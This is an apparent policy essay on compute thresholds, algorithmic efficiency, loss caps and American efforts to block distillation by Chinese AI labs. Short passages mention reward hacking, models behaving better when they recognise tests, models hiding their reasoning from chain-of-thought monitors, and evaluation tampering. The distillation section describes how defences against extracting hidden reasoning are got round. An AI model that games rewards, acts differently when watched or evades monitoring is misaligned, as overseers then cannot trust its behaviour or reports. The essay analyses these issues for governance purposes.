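Suppose the avoidable loss falls in proportion to C^(−a) with the old architecture and C^(−b) with the new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. The new architecture then saves compute by a factor proportional to C^(1 − a/b). If a is 0.07 and b is 0.10, the exponent is 0.3, and the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Compute budgets for notable models have grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so the measured saving would grow by about 53 percent a year (4.1^0.3 = 1.53) even if nobody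 invented anything new.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to typical compute budgets for 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain in compute efficiency since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. Measured logarithmically, 88 percent of that gain came from the Transformer and a better division of compute between parameters and training text, and the value of both changes depends on scale.

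The extrapolation is very long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and they did not test better data or reinforcement learning. Epoch AI adds that models kept improving during a year when training compute hardly grew, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Still, the result makes it risky to apply one annual rate to developers of every size.

### What small developers gain

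Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount of compute, better algorithms provide only about a 20-fold gain, which is smaller than the gain from a decade of chip improvements. Mertens and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found the largest efficiency gains in small models. The compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

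But "small" means different things in the two papers. The most efficient model in the 50-fold comparison took about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 250,000 times the tiny budget. Its developer could also use better data and the outputs of larger models, neither of which Gundlach and colleagues tested. A developer with a moderate budget can thus gain a great deal from algorithmic progress, much more than one with a few ordinary computers can.

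Small developers can reach abilities that others already have, but they are unlikely to reach new ones first. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to the amount of training compute, which rose almost 5,000-fold between the best models at the start and end of their data.

How long a developer with less compute must wait to match today's leader depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need about four years at 3 times a year, two years at 10 times, and just over one year at 60 times. Secrecy could lengthen the wait. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with small budgets will still catch up eventually, as long as shared progress does not stop completely.

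### Would limits on compute slow the search for cheaper routes?

Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so a limit on compute might also delay the methods that would make the limit easier to get around. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original experiments took. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of the 2019 model GPT-2, or under a cap of eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

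The count treats every innovation as equally valuable, although some matter more than others. But even the most valuable one, the Transformer, needed little compute. The experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight older chips, which had roughly a hundredth of the capacity of eight H100s.

Barnett's totals, however, leave out failed experiments and most of the larger-scale tests that follow a method's invention, and compute may matter most in those tests. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes experiments in which three improvements that work at any scale together cut compute needs by a factor of 3.5, whereas methods that need scale can cut them by a factor of 10 to 50. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, seemed to offer little when researchers introduced it in 2019, because their models were too small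 to run short of memory. Under a strict compute cap, researchers might invent such a method without ever discovering how useful it is at larger scale.

Small experiments can sometimes reveal a method's value before it is used at scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage in models with fewer than 30 million parameters by comparing how quickly loss fell with each architecture. A developer under a compute cap could do the same, but would have to trust that the results extrapolate to larger models.

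A compute cap would probably slow the discovery of less compute-intensive routes somewhat, and it would do more to stop developers from using methods that help only at large scale. Its effect on discovery may be growing. Barnett found that, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continues to 2028, the median innovation in this group will need about 10^24 FLOP, and even a fairly generous cap could block many experiments.

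Researchers would also adapt to a limit on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found so many methods suited to large scale because companies were scaling up. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that need little compute, which such a limit is least able to control.

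## What do compute thresholds catch, and what do they miss?

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law applies to a model or its developer. The laws discussed here require the developer to assess risks, publish safety plans or report incidents, but they don't forbid training above the threshold. Because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, a fixed threshold gradually misses models with abilities that once took enough compute to exceed it. The models it catches also depend on which parts of the training route the law counts.

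### What each law counts

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. According to the Act's preamble, the total includes any activity meant to improve the model's capabilities before release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model). The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

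A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of users, and it can change the threshold.

Many companies start from somebody else's model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties for the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

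California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times as high. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The strictest duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models distilled from them using more than $5 million of compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). New York was then the only one of these jurisdictions to explicitly cover a small model because of the model it was distilled from. The governor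 signed the final version in March 2026. It dropped the clause on distilled models and the requirement that a frontier model's compute cost more than $100 million, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The definition and the $500 million revenue test now follow California's.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

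### One pipeline, several totals

Suppose a company trains a large model and then distils it into a smaller one. The amounts in this table are invented but realistic, and the figures for reinforcement learning include the compute used to generate the model's attempts.

| Part of the pipeline | FLOP | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model: pretraining | 6 × 10^25 | counts | counts |
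| Large model: synthetic text from an older model | 1.5 × 10^25 | counts | not mentioned |
| Large model: reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 | counts | counts |
| **Large model: total** | | **1.05 × 10^26, above 10^25** | **9 × 10^25, below 10^26** |
| Small model: running the large model as teacher | 4 × 10^24 | probably counts | not mentioned |
| Small model: training on the teacher's outputs | 6 × 10^24 | counts | counts |
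| Small model: reinforcement learning | 1 × 10^24 | counts | counts |
| **Small model: total** | | **1.1 × 10^25, above 10^25** | **7 × 10^24, below 10^26** |

The two American totals depend on the assumption that compute counts only if the definition mentions it. If California counted the compute used to generate the synthetic text, the large model would be over the threshold. A developer close to 10^26 could therefore stay below it by using more compute to generate synthetic text and less for the training run. Epoch AI notes that the revoked federal order did not count synthetic data either, so it would have given the same result as California's law.

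Training the small model took 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Running the teacher adds enough compute to cross it, if that counts as generating synthetic data. This is a natural reading if the teacher writes text, but less certain if the teacher only supplies probabilities for existing text. If the teacher's own training also counted, the total would be about 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP, above every threshold in the table. Epoch AI finds that current policies typically count only the small model's training run.

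New York's original clause would not have covered this small model, because its teacher used less than 10^26 FLOP. With another 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the teacher would have been a frontier model and the clause would have applied. The distillation would cost roughly $14 million, assuming chips that sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rent for $2 an hour. Under the final law, the small model is far below the threshold, however capable its teacher is.

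A good reason not to add all of the teacher's training compute to every student's is that even very weak students would then count as frontier models. A company may distil one large model into a dozen small ones, including some that run on a phone and can do very little. New York's $5 million minimum was a crude way to exclude the weakest students.

Now suppose the company publishes the large model's parameters, and a second company adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. This is three times the amount that would bring a new model under the EU presumption, but it is less than a third of 1.05 × 10^26, so under the Commission's guidelines the second company does not take on the developer's duties. California's law has a higher threshold but is stricter in this case, because its definition appears to add the modification to the original run, which gives 1.2 × 10^26 and makes the result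 a frontier model.

### Frontier models below the threshold

A disclosure from Anthropic in December 2026 suggests that 10^26 FLOP no longer separates frontier models from other models. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year used less, and that "in many cases they used considerably less". These compute totals include post-training and reinforcement learning, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose clarification backslashN (2026) relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. McCandlish described these models as "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities".

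Anthropic did not give totals for individual models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of frontier models, guessed in a comment on the same post that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, used more than 10^26 FLOP and that several versions of Opus used less. If Anthropic's figure excludes compute for synthetic data or teacher models, the same models would have higher totals under EU rules.

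Anthropic had once expected its models to be much bigger by now. In early 2025 it told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Willison quoted the exchange at the time. IT之家 reports that McCandlish now attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

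In California, some duties apply to the company as a whole and others only to particular models. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP, it is a frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. But the law requires developers to publish a report before release, and to report serious incidents, only for frontier models. Those duties don't cover a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, even if it is the most capable model available in some field. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts open models, outside the rules.

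The EU's threshold is less affected. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP is at eight times the threshold, and the Commission could designate a model below it as having systemic risk.

Anthropic has some interest in being seen as efficient, and nobody outside the company can check the figure. But the disclosure also weakens the case for exempting its own models. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^25 would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. He also acknowledged that publishing the information put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

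Nesov's comment points to another difficulty, which is that the number of operations a chip can do per second depends on the precision of the numbers. Developers can train with 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones, and NVIDIA's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many 8-bit operations per second. The same chips running for the same time could therefore do 5 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit or 2.2 × 10^26 in 8-bit. California's definition counts both kinds equally, so a developer near the threshold could cross it just by changing the number format.

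### Why the total is a poor guide to ability

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so any threshold written into law will soon be wrong. Newer small models repeatedly outperformed older large ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, outperformed Falcon with 180 billion, released the year before.

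The two models in that example differ less in compute than in size, because developers trained the smaller one on much more text. By the rule of six, Llama 3 took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24, so Falcon used about five times as much compute, though it has twenty-two times as many parameters. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would still have caught Falcon, the weaker model, and missed Llama 3.

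In a 2025 post written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI objects that the law adds together kinds of compute with very different effects. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which probably started from the same base model. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on the GPQA Diamond science questions and 50 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77 and 95 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the added reasoning training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that the same amount of extra pretraining would have barely changed the scores. Part of the gain also came from o1's longer answers.

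DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, is a similar case. Its score on the AIME 2024 math exam rose from 10 to 71 percent over 8,000 training steps, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. A regulator who looked only at total compute would have seen an increase of about 20 percent.

The total may also leave out other kinds of compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining it, an unusually high share. Developers also train reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and use models to filter data or build practice environments. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used models to create sets of tools, tasks and marking schemes. Creating such a set may take little compute relative to its effect on what the model learns.

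Lawmakers could fix some of this by counting more activities, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give each one. If a unit of reinforcement learning compute added ten times as much ability as a unit of pretraining compute, a weighted total could reflect that, but the ratio depends on the base model, the quality of the reward and how much reinforcement learning the model has already had. Epoch AI concludes that researchers understand these interactions too poorly to build a reliable formula. A complicated formula would also give developers more ways to shift work into the categories that count least.

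### Abilities gained after training

Even a perfect account of training would miss improvements that come later. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call these "non-model gains" in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They divide them into three kinds:

- Inference gain comes from using more compute per task. One technique for combining many attempts brought a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
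- Systems gain comes from what developers build around a model, such as tools, long-running agent software or fine-tuning for one narrow use. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw.
- Asset gain comes from resources that the model's developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised equipment. A government could connect a model to its own collection of undisclosed software vulnerabilities.

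These gains vary widely in size. Goemans and colleagues point out that most software built on frontier models does not extend what the models can do. They also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute would have, although a gain that large on one task is weak evidence about general ability.

Gains from the systems built around models spread more easily than models do. Once someone publishes the design of an effective agent, anyone can combine it with an available model, including one below every compute threshold. Better base models can also make complex systems more useful, so these gains may grow as models improve. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

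Goemans and colleagues direct their argument at model-level governance in general, including tests for dangerous capabilities before release. A developer who tests a model in March cannot test it with agent software that somebody else will write in September. Capability gains from outside the model are therefore a reason to keep checking models after release, but not a reason to prefer capability tests to compute thresholds. Goemans and colleagues propose adding other measures to model-level rules rather than replacing those rules.

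Continual learning would create a more basic problem for counting compute, because if a model's parameters kept changing while people used it, there would be no obvious date to stop counting its training compute. A model could be below the threshold at release and cross it months later, and different copies might cross it at different times.

### The case for a cheap filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of risk. Heim and Koessler argued that compute should be used to select models for closer scrutiny, but should not determine on its own what a developer must do about them. Compute is practical for this purpose because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, an auditor can check the amount afterwards, and the same unit applies to every company. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a threshold mainly affects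 developers who can afford to comply.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from autumn 2024, describes a system in which regulators would require tests for dangerous capabilities in every model above a compute threshold, and would restrict only the models that failed. If a new generation of models turned out to be harmless, regulators could raise the threshold. Testing every model would burden startups with expensive evaluations, and nearly all the models tested would pose no danger.

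Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of them have a dangerous ability, and a thorough test costs $500,000. Testing every model would cost $500 million. A compute threshold that selects 40 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones, would reduce the cost to $20 million and miss one dangerous model, which seems like a good tradeoff.

But if training then becomes more efficient and four more of the dangerous models fall below the threshold, the regulator misses five models instead of one, while testing costs about the same. The regulator's own test results would not reveal the problem, because nobody tests the models below the threshold. The regulator therefore needs some independent check on those models.

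The essay's case depends on the observation that, when it was written, the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. This may still be true of the very best models, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that it is no longer true of all models near the frontier, where a 10^26 filter has to work. The disclosure therefore undermines the 10^26 threshold more than it undermines the two-step system, which would still work with a threshold low enough to include those models.

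The essay already addressed part of this problem when OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared. It suggested counting compute used for reinforcement learning, or even inference, toward the threshold, or adding a clause to cover models with capabilities similar to those of models above it. It called such a clause "a bit of a fudge". Earlier versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included one.

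### Lower or moving thresholds

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. According to IT之家, Anthropic supported SB 53 while calling its threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) later proposed 10^25 FLOP for US federal law, with a government agency reviewing the criteria at least once a year.

Lowering the threshold gains time, but the threshold still becomes outdated as the compute needed for a given ability falls. A tenfold cut offsets about two years of progress if that compute falls by a factor of 3 a year, and one year if it falls by a factor of 10.

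A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore roughly double the number of models covered. The forecast, made in April 2025, extrapolates growth in compute, so it will be too high if more developers make progress without larger runs.

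Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. A rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This keeps the regulator's workload manageable and helps find new dangers where they are likely to appear first, but it is a bad way to track a danger that already exists. If 5 × 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a model that can help make a biological weapon, it will still be enough when the largest run reaches 10^27 FLOP, but the threshold will have risen to 10^26 FLOP and the rule will miss that model.

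A compute threshold for finding new abilities can rise with the frontier, but one for tracking known abilities as they spread to smaller developers has to fall as the compute needed to produce them falls. Eventually the falling threshold covers so many models that it no longer filters anything.

### Testing capabilities instead

A rule based on capabilities would avoid most of these accounting problems. It would treat two models alike if they could do the same things, whether their abilities came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a teacher model. Anthropic's framework suggests that such a rule may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

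A regulator can apply a compute threshold to a planned training run, but can test a model's capabilities only once it exists. Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. GPT-4o and o3 showed that an estimate of what can be built on a base model may be much too low. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, which is easier to answer than what the model could ever do. A test that simulates a criminal with $10,000 would then have a different budget from one that simulates a government, and might give different results.

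The US government now selects models by their capabilities, under a voluntary scheme whose details are secret. President Trump's order of June 2026 allowed the benchmarking process that identifies a "covered frontier model" to be classified, and left the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, including its thresholds. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train for the tests, but a small company also can't tell in advance whether its next model will qualify. It could easily work that out from a compute threshold.

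A regulator could require full testing of any model that exceeds either a compute threshold or a benchmark score. This would catch a strong distilled model even if it fell below the compute threshold. The screening would take little extra work, because developers already run standard benchmarks on nearly every serious model, and a combined score such as the ECI needs only a few results. However, a developer could deliberately make a model score badly, and a model that is dangerous in only one field could have a low general score.

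### Rules that apply to companies

Another option is to regulate developers based on their size. Moving spending from pretraining to reinforcement learning or distillation doesn't change a company's size, so such a rule doesn't depend on the training route. California and New York only partly take this approach, because a company's revenue matters only if it has a model above 10^26 operations.

Anthropic's proposal has the same structure with a lower compute threshold. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no product yet. Once a company is covered, its regular risk reports must include all the models it serves to customers. If the company in the worked example is large enough to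 qualify, these reports would include its small distilled model, whatever that model's own training compute.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in October 2026 to the threshold in a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, writing that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents the proposals in its framework. If the bill keeps the framework's revenue and spending tests, a startup with a 10^25 FLOP model and $50 million in revenue would be exempt. Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a bill that used only the compute threshold.

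Tests based on a developer's revenue or spending could miss a small company that makes a dangerous model by distilling another company's frontier model or fine-tuning an open one. The framework would have large developers report attempts to distil their models. Those reports could alert a regulator to the small company's model, but the framework's testing duties would not apply to it.

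## What happens when a rule restricts one training procedure?

A company that wants its models to have some ability will usually take the cheapest permitted training route to it. If a rule forbids that route, the company moves to the next cheapest and pays the difference. The rule therefore achieves little when another route costs about the same, but it might keep the ability from appearing at all when no other route works.

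### How long a ban delays an ability

Suppose the cheapest route to some ability takes 10^25 FLOP, which is all a developer can afford, and the next cheapest takes 10^26. If a rule forbids the first route, the developer has to wait until the other one becomes affordable. With efficiency improving threefold a year, that route will need 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and it will fit the budget shortly afterwards. In general,

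delay = ln(cost of the next route / cost of the banned route) / ln(yearly efficiency gain)

which here is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. The delay depends heavily on both numbers:

| Compute the next route needs | Delay if efficiency triples each year | Delay if efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 times as much | 2.1 years | 1 year |
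| 100 times as much | 4.2 years | 2 years |

A tenfold gap in training compute is realistic. Ruiloba Portilla notes that reasoning training raised scores on some tests about as much as using ten times the training compute would have. On that estimate, a ban on reasoning training in 2024 would have delayed those scores by about two years. The gap could be much larger for long tasks done by agents.

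The formula assumes that the developer's budget stays fixed. If the budget also grows fourfold a year, as training budgets recently have, it grows 12-fold a year relative to the cost of the next route, and the delay shrinks to 11 months. A company that can already pay ten times as much faces a higher cost but no delay. The same ban could therefore delay a startup by two years and barely affect a large company.

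It also assumes that the next route leads to the same ability, that compute is the only cost, that the developer obeys the rule, and that research on the permitted route continues at its usual pace. That research might well speed up, because people would move to it from the forbidden route.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the delay happens only once. If both routes get cheaper at the same rate, the developer stays 2.1 years behind where it would have been but advances as fast as before. A government that wants a longer delay has to restrict the next route too.

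### Inputs that every route needs

The main exception is a rule that limits something every route needs. Pretraining, reinforcement learning, running a teacher model and generating synthetic data all use the same kinds of chips. If a government limits a company's total compute, the company can still choose the route that makes the best use of that compute, but it can't escape the limit by changing routes.

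In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) apply this idea to a company's entire research programme. They propose a definition of capabilities activities for a cap on all the compute that a company uses to improve AI capabilities. They want the cap to slow progress even if companies relabel their work to avoid it. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss useful capabilities work, and they ignore activities that need little compute.

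Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They exclude some safety research and product development so that companies can use their remaining compute to make models safer and outsiders can keep access to the models. But every exclusion gives companies a category to move restricted work into. Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exclusions for narrow safety and product work if it proves too hard to judge what qualifies.

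Governments may prefer to restrict a single procedure because a rule on a shared input also affects many people who pose no danger. A limit on compute also weakens as algorithms improve.

### A cap on pretraining loss

In a November 2026 essay that OpenAI published with its loss figures, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. His main worry is that AI will start to make discoveries in pretraining research as suddenly as it did in mathematics, possibly in 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

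Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, argued for a similar approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. They called perplexity OpenAI's closest approximation to a model's IQ and wanted to use it alongside other evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models.

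One clear advantage of a loss cap over a compute cap is that a better algorithm only brings the developer to the limit sooner. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Zvi considered perplexity a better basis for limits than compute, though not necessarily the right basis. Within pretraining, a loss cap leaves developers little room to substitute one improvement for another, because more data, a larger network and a better architecture all lower the loss toward the same limit.

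A developer that reached a loss cap could still improve its model with reinforcement learning, distillation and longer reasoning. OpenAI's o3 far outscored GPT-4o at almost the same loss, so the gains could be large. A loss cap would eventually stop progress only if loss limits what post-training can achieve, and nobody has established whether it does.

Kaplan also objects that developers could game the measure. According to IT之家, he cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Developers normally try to lower loss, but under a cap they would benefit from making it look higher, which is easy. Suppose a model chooses between two possible next tokens, gives one a probability of 90 percent, and is right 90 percent of the time. Its average loss on such tokens is about 0.33. If the developer flattens the probabilities to 75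 and 25 percent before the test, the model still ranks the same token first, but its loss rises to 0.40. The developer can reverse this afterwards by changing one setting.

An auditor with access to the model could detect this trick by trying other settings. A developer could also stop pretraining just short of the cap and train the model on the rest of the text in a later stage under another name, which would be harder to deal with. Mid-training already blurs the boundary between pretraining and later stages, so the rule would have to specify when to measure the loss.

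### Would a loss cap make models less safe?

Kaplan's more serious objection is that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Flawed reward environments can directly teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals, and the o3 experiment on reward-seeking gives some reason to worry about this. If developers made up for a weaker base model with more reinforcement learning, the cap might leave the model's capabilities unchanged and make its dispositions worse.

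In support, Kaplan points to automated misalignment scores from Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. The scores fall as the pretrained models get larger:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This is weak evidence about a loss cap. The score falls by 16 percent from the smallest model to the largest, but there are only four models, all from one company, and they may differ in post-training as well as size. Kaplan warns that larger models are also more aware of being evaluated, so they may simply behave better when they recognise a test. A proper comparison would test two models with the same abilities, one with more pretraining and the other with more reinforcement learning, in situations they don't recognise as tests.

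The scores also don't address the concern behind Pachocki's cap, that people may lose the ability to monitor strong models. Kaplan concedes part of this point. A stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought when asked to. More pretraining could therefore produce a model that behaves better but is harder to check. Kaplan thinks stronger monitoring models would still help catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with an evaluation.

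Kaplan would combine several measures instead of relying on a loss threshold:

- benchmarks of the finished model, such as the ECI
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors who work inside the company
- a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor.

The benchmarks would detect an ability regardless of which training stage produced it, but only after training. The waiting period restricts an input to every training route, since a new model could speed up research on all of them at once. Kaplan agrees with OpenAI that companies must not let AI develop its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, without human oversight.

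The two companies disagree less than the argument over perplexity suggests. Pachocki wanted other measurements from the start, and OpenAI's statement says shared standards must "accommodate different technical approaches", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. They still have to agree on which measurements a rule would use to restrict a developer whose loss was below the cap but whose finished model was dangerous.

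Voluntary limits on training need other companies to adopt them too. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and says it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards. If only one company limits its training, customers can switch to a competitor's model, even if no cheaper training route exists.

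### The campaign against distillation

American companies are trying to block distillation, a training procedure that many of their Chinese competitors use. Their reasons are partly commercial, but the effort is a useful test of the substitution argument because it restricts only that procedure.

According to ChinaTalk, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that this alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past. It estimates that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 months of that.

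These figures fit the delay formula. A 16-fold difference in compute corresponds to a 13-month delay if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, which is close to the 12-fold growth that comes from budgets growing fourfold and efficiency threefold. At that rate, each halving of compute adds about 3.25 months of delay. Distillation therefore helps the Chinese developers as much as quadrupling their compute would.

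Blocking distillation completely would add a one-time delay of at most about half a year for Chinese developers. ChinaTalk suspects that following American progress saves them somewhat more than 6.5 months in total, because distillation is only one way to do it. They also learn from published methods, and they can wait for the datasets and reinforcement-learning environments that American companies use to become cheaper. If a laboratory waits a few months and buys the same environments for a tenth of the price, it can spend the savings on something else.

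IFP's estimate of 6.5 months is based on limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. It also doesn't cover what these developers would do after losing the route. They might get much better at reinforcement learning if they had to.

### How well can companies block it?

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90 to 99 percent less data. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to less than 1 percent.

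Even a large reduction in the exchanges available for distillation may leave enough data to train on. In September 2026, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns. A 99 percent reduction would leave about 2 million, more than twice the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its distilled Qwen model. The remaining exchanges would be less useful without the full reasoning, but researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on those reconstructions improved substantially.

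Hiding a model's reasoning does less to stop competitors from copying its skill as a programming agent than its skill in mathematics. When Claude works as an agent through Anthropic's API, its edits and commands have to reach the user's computer, so the user can record them. A competitor can keep the recordings in which the finished code passes its tests, train a model on them, and then add its own reinforcement learning. Access is also hard to control. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers offer Claude through proxies abroad, and some sell their customers' prompts and outputs as training data.

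RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models worse. The substitution argument supports this. If distillation costs a company a quarter as much as its best alternative, the defences would have to quadruple that cost before the company had a reason to switch. RAND concludes that broader policy tools may be needed.

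### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The first reports of delays appeared in late November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which carries a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes problems at the Chinese developers Z.AI and Moonshot. Both companies face a new American rule on chips and better defences against distillation, and the effects of the two are easy to confuse.

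The rule took effect on November 19. It requires a licence for Chinese companies to use more than roughly 750 H100 chips' worth of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. Operators that already provided such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

| | Attributed to distillation defences | Attributed to limits on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5, planned for November, is late partly for this reason | Release could slip from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later |
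| Moonshot | Development has slowed, by an unstated amount | The usual six months between major releases could become 12 or more if the company loses all its overseas compute |

Z.AI's model was already behind schedule when the rule was introduced, so the rule can't explain much of that delay. "Partly" also allows for other causes, and a planned model of about 3 trillion parameters could easily be late without interference. The longer delays are forecasts about compute, and Moonshot's forecast applies only to a complete loss of access. Nobody has measured how much time either company lost to the distillation defences alone.

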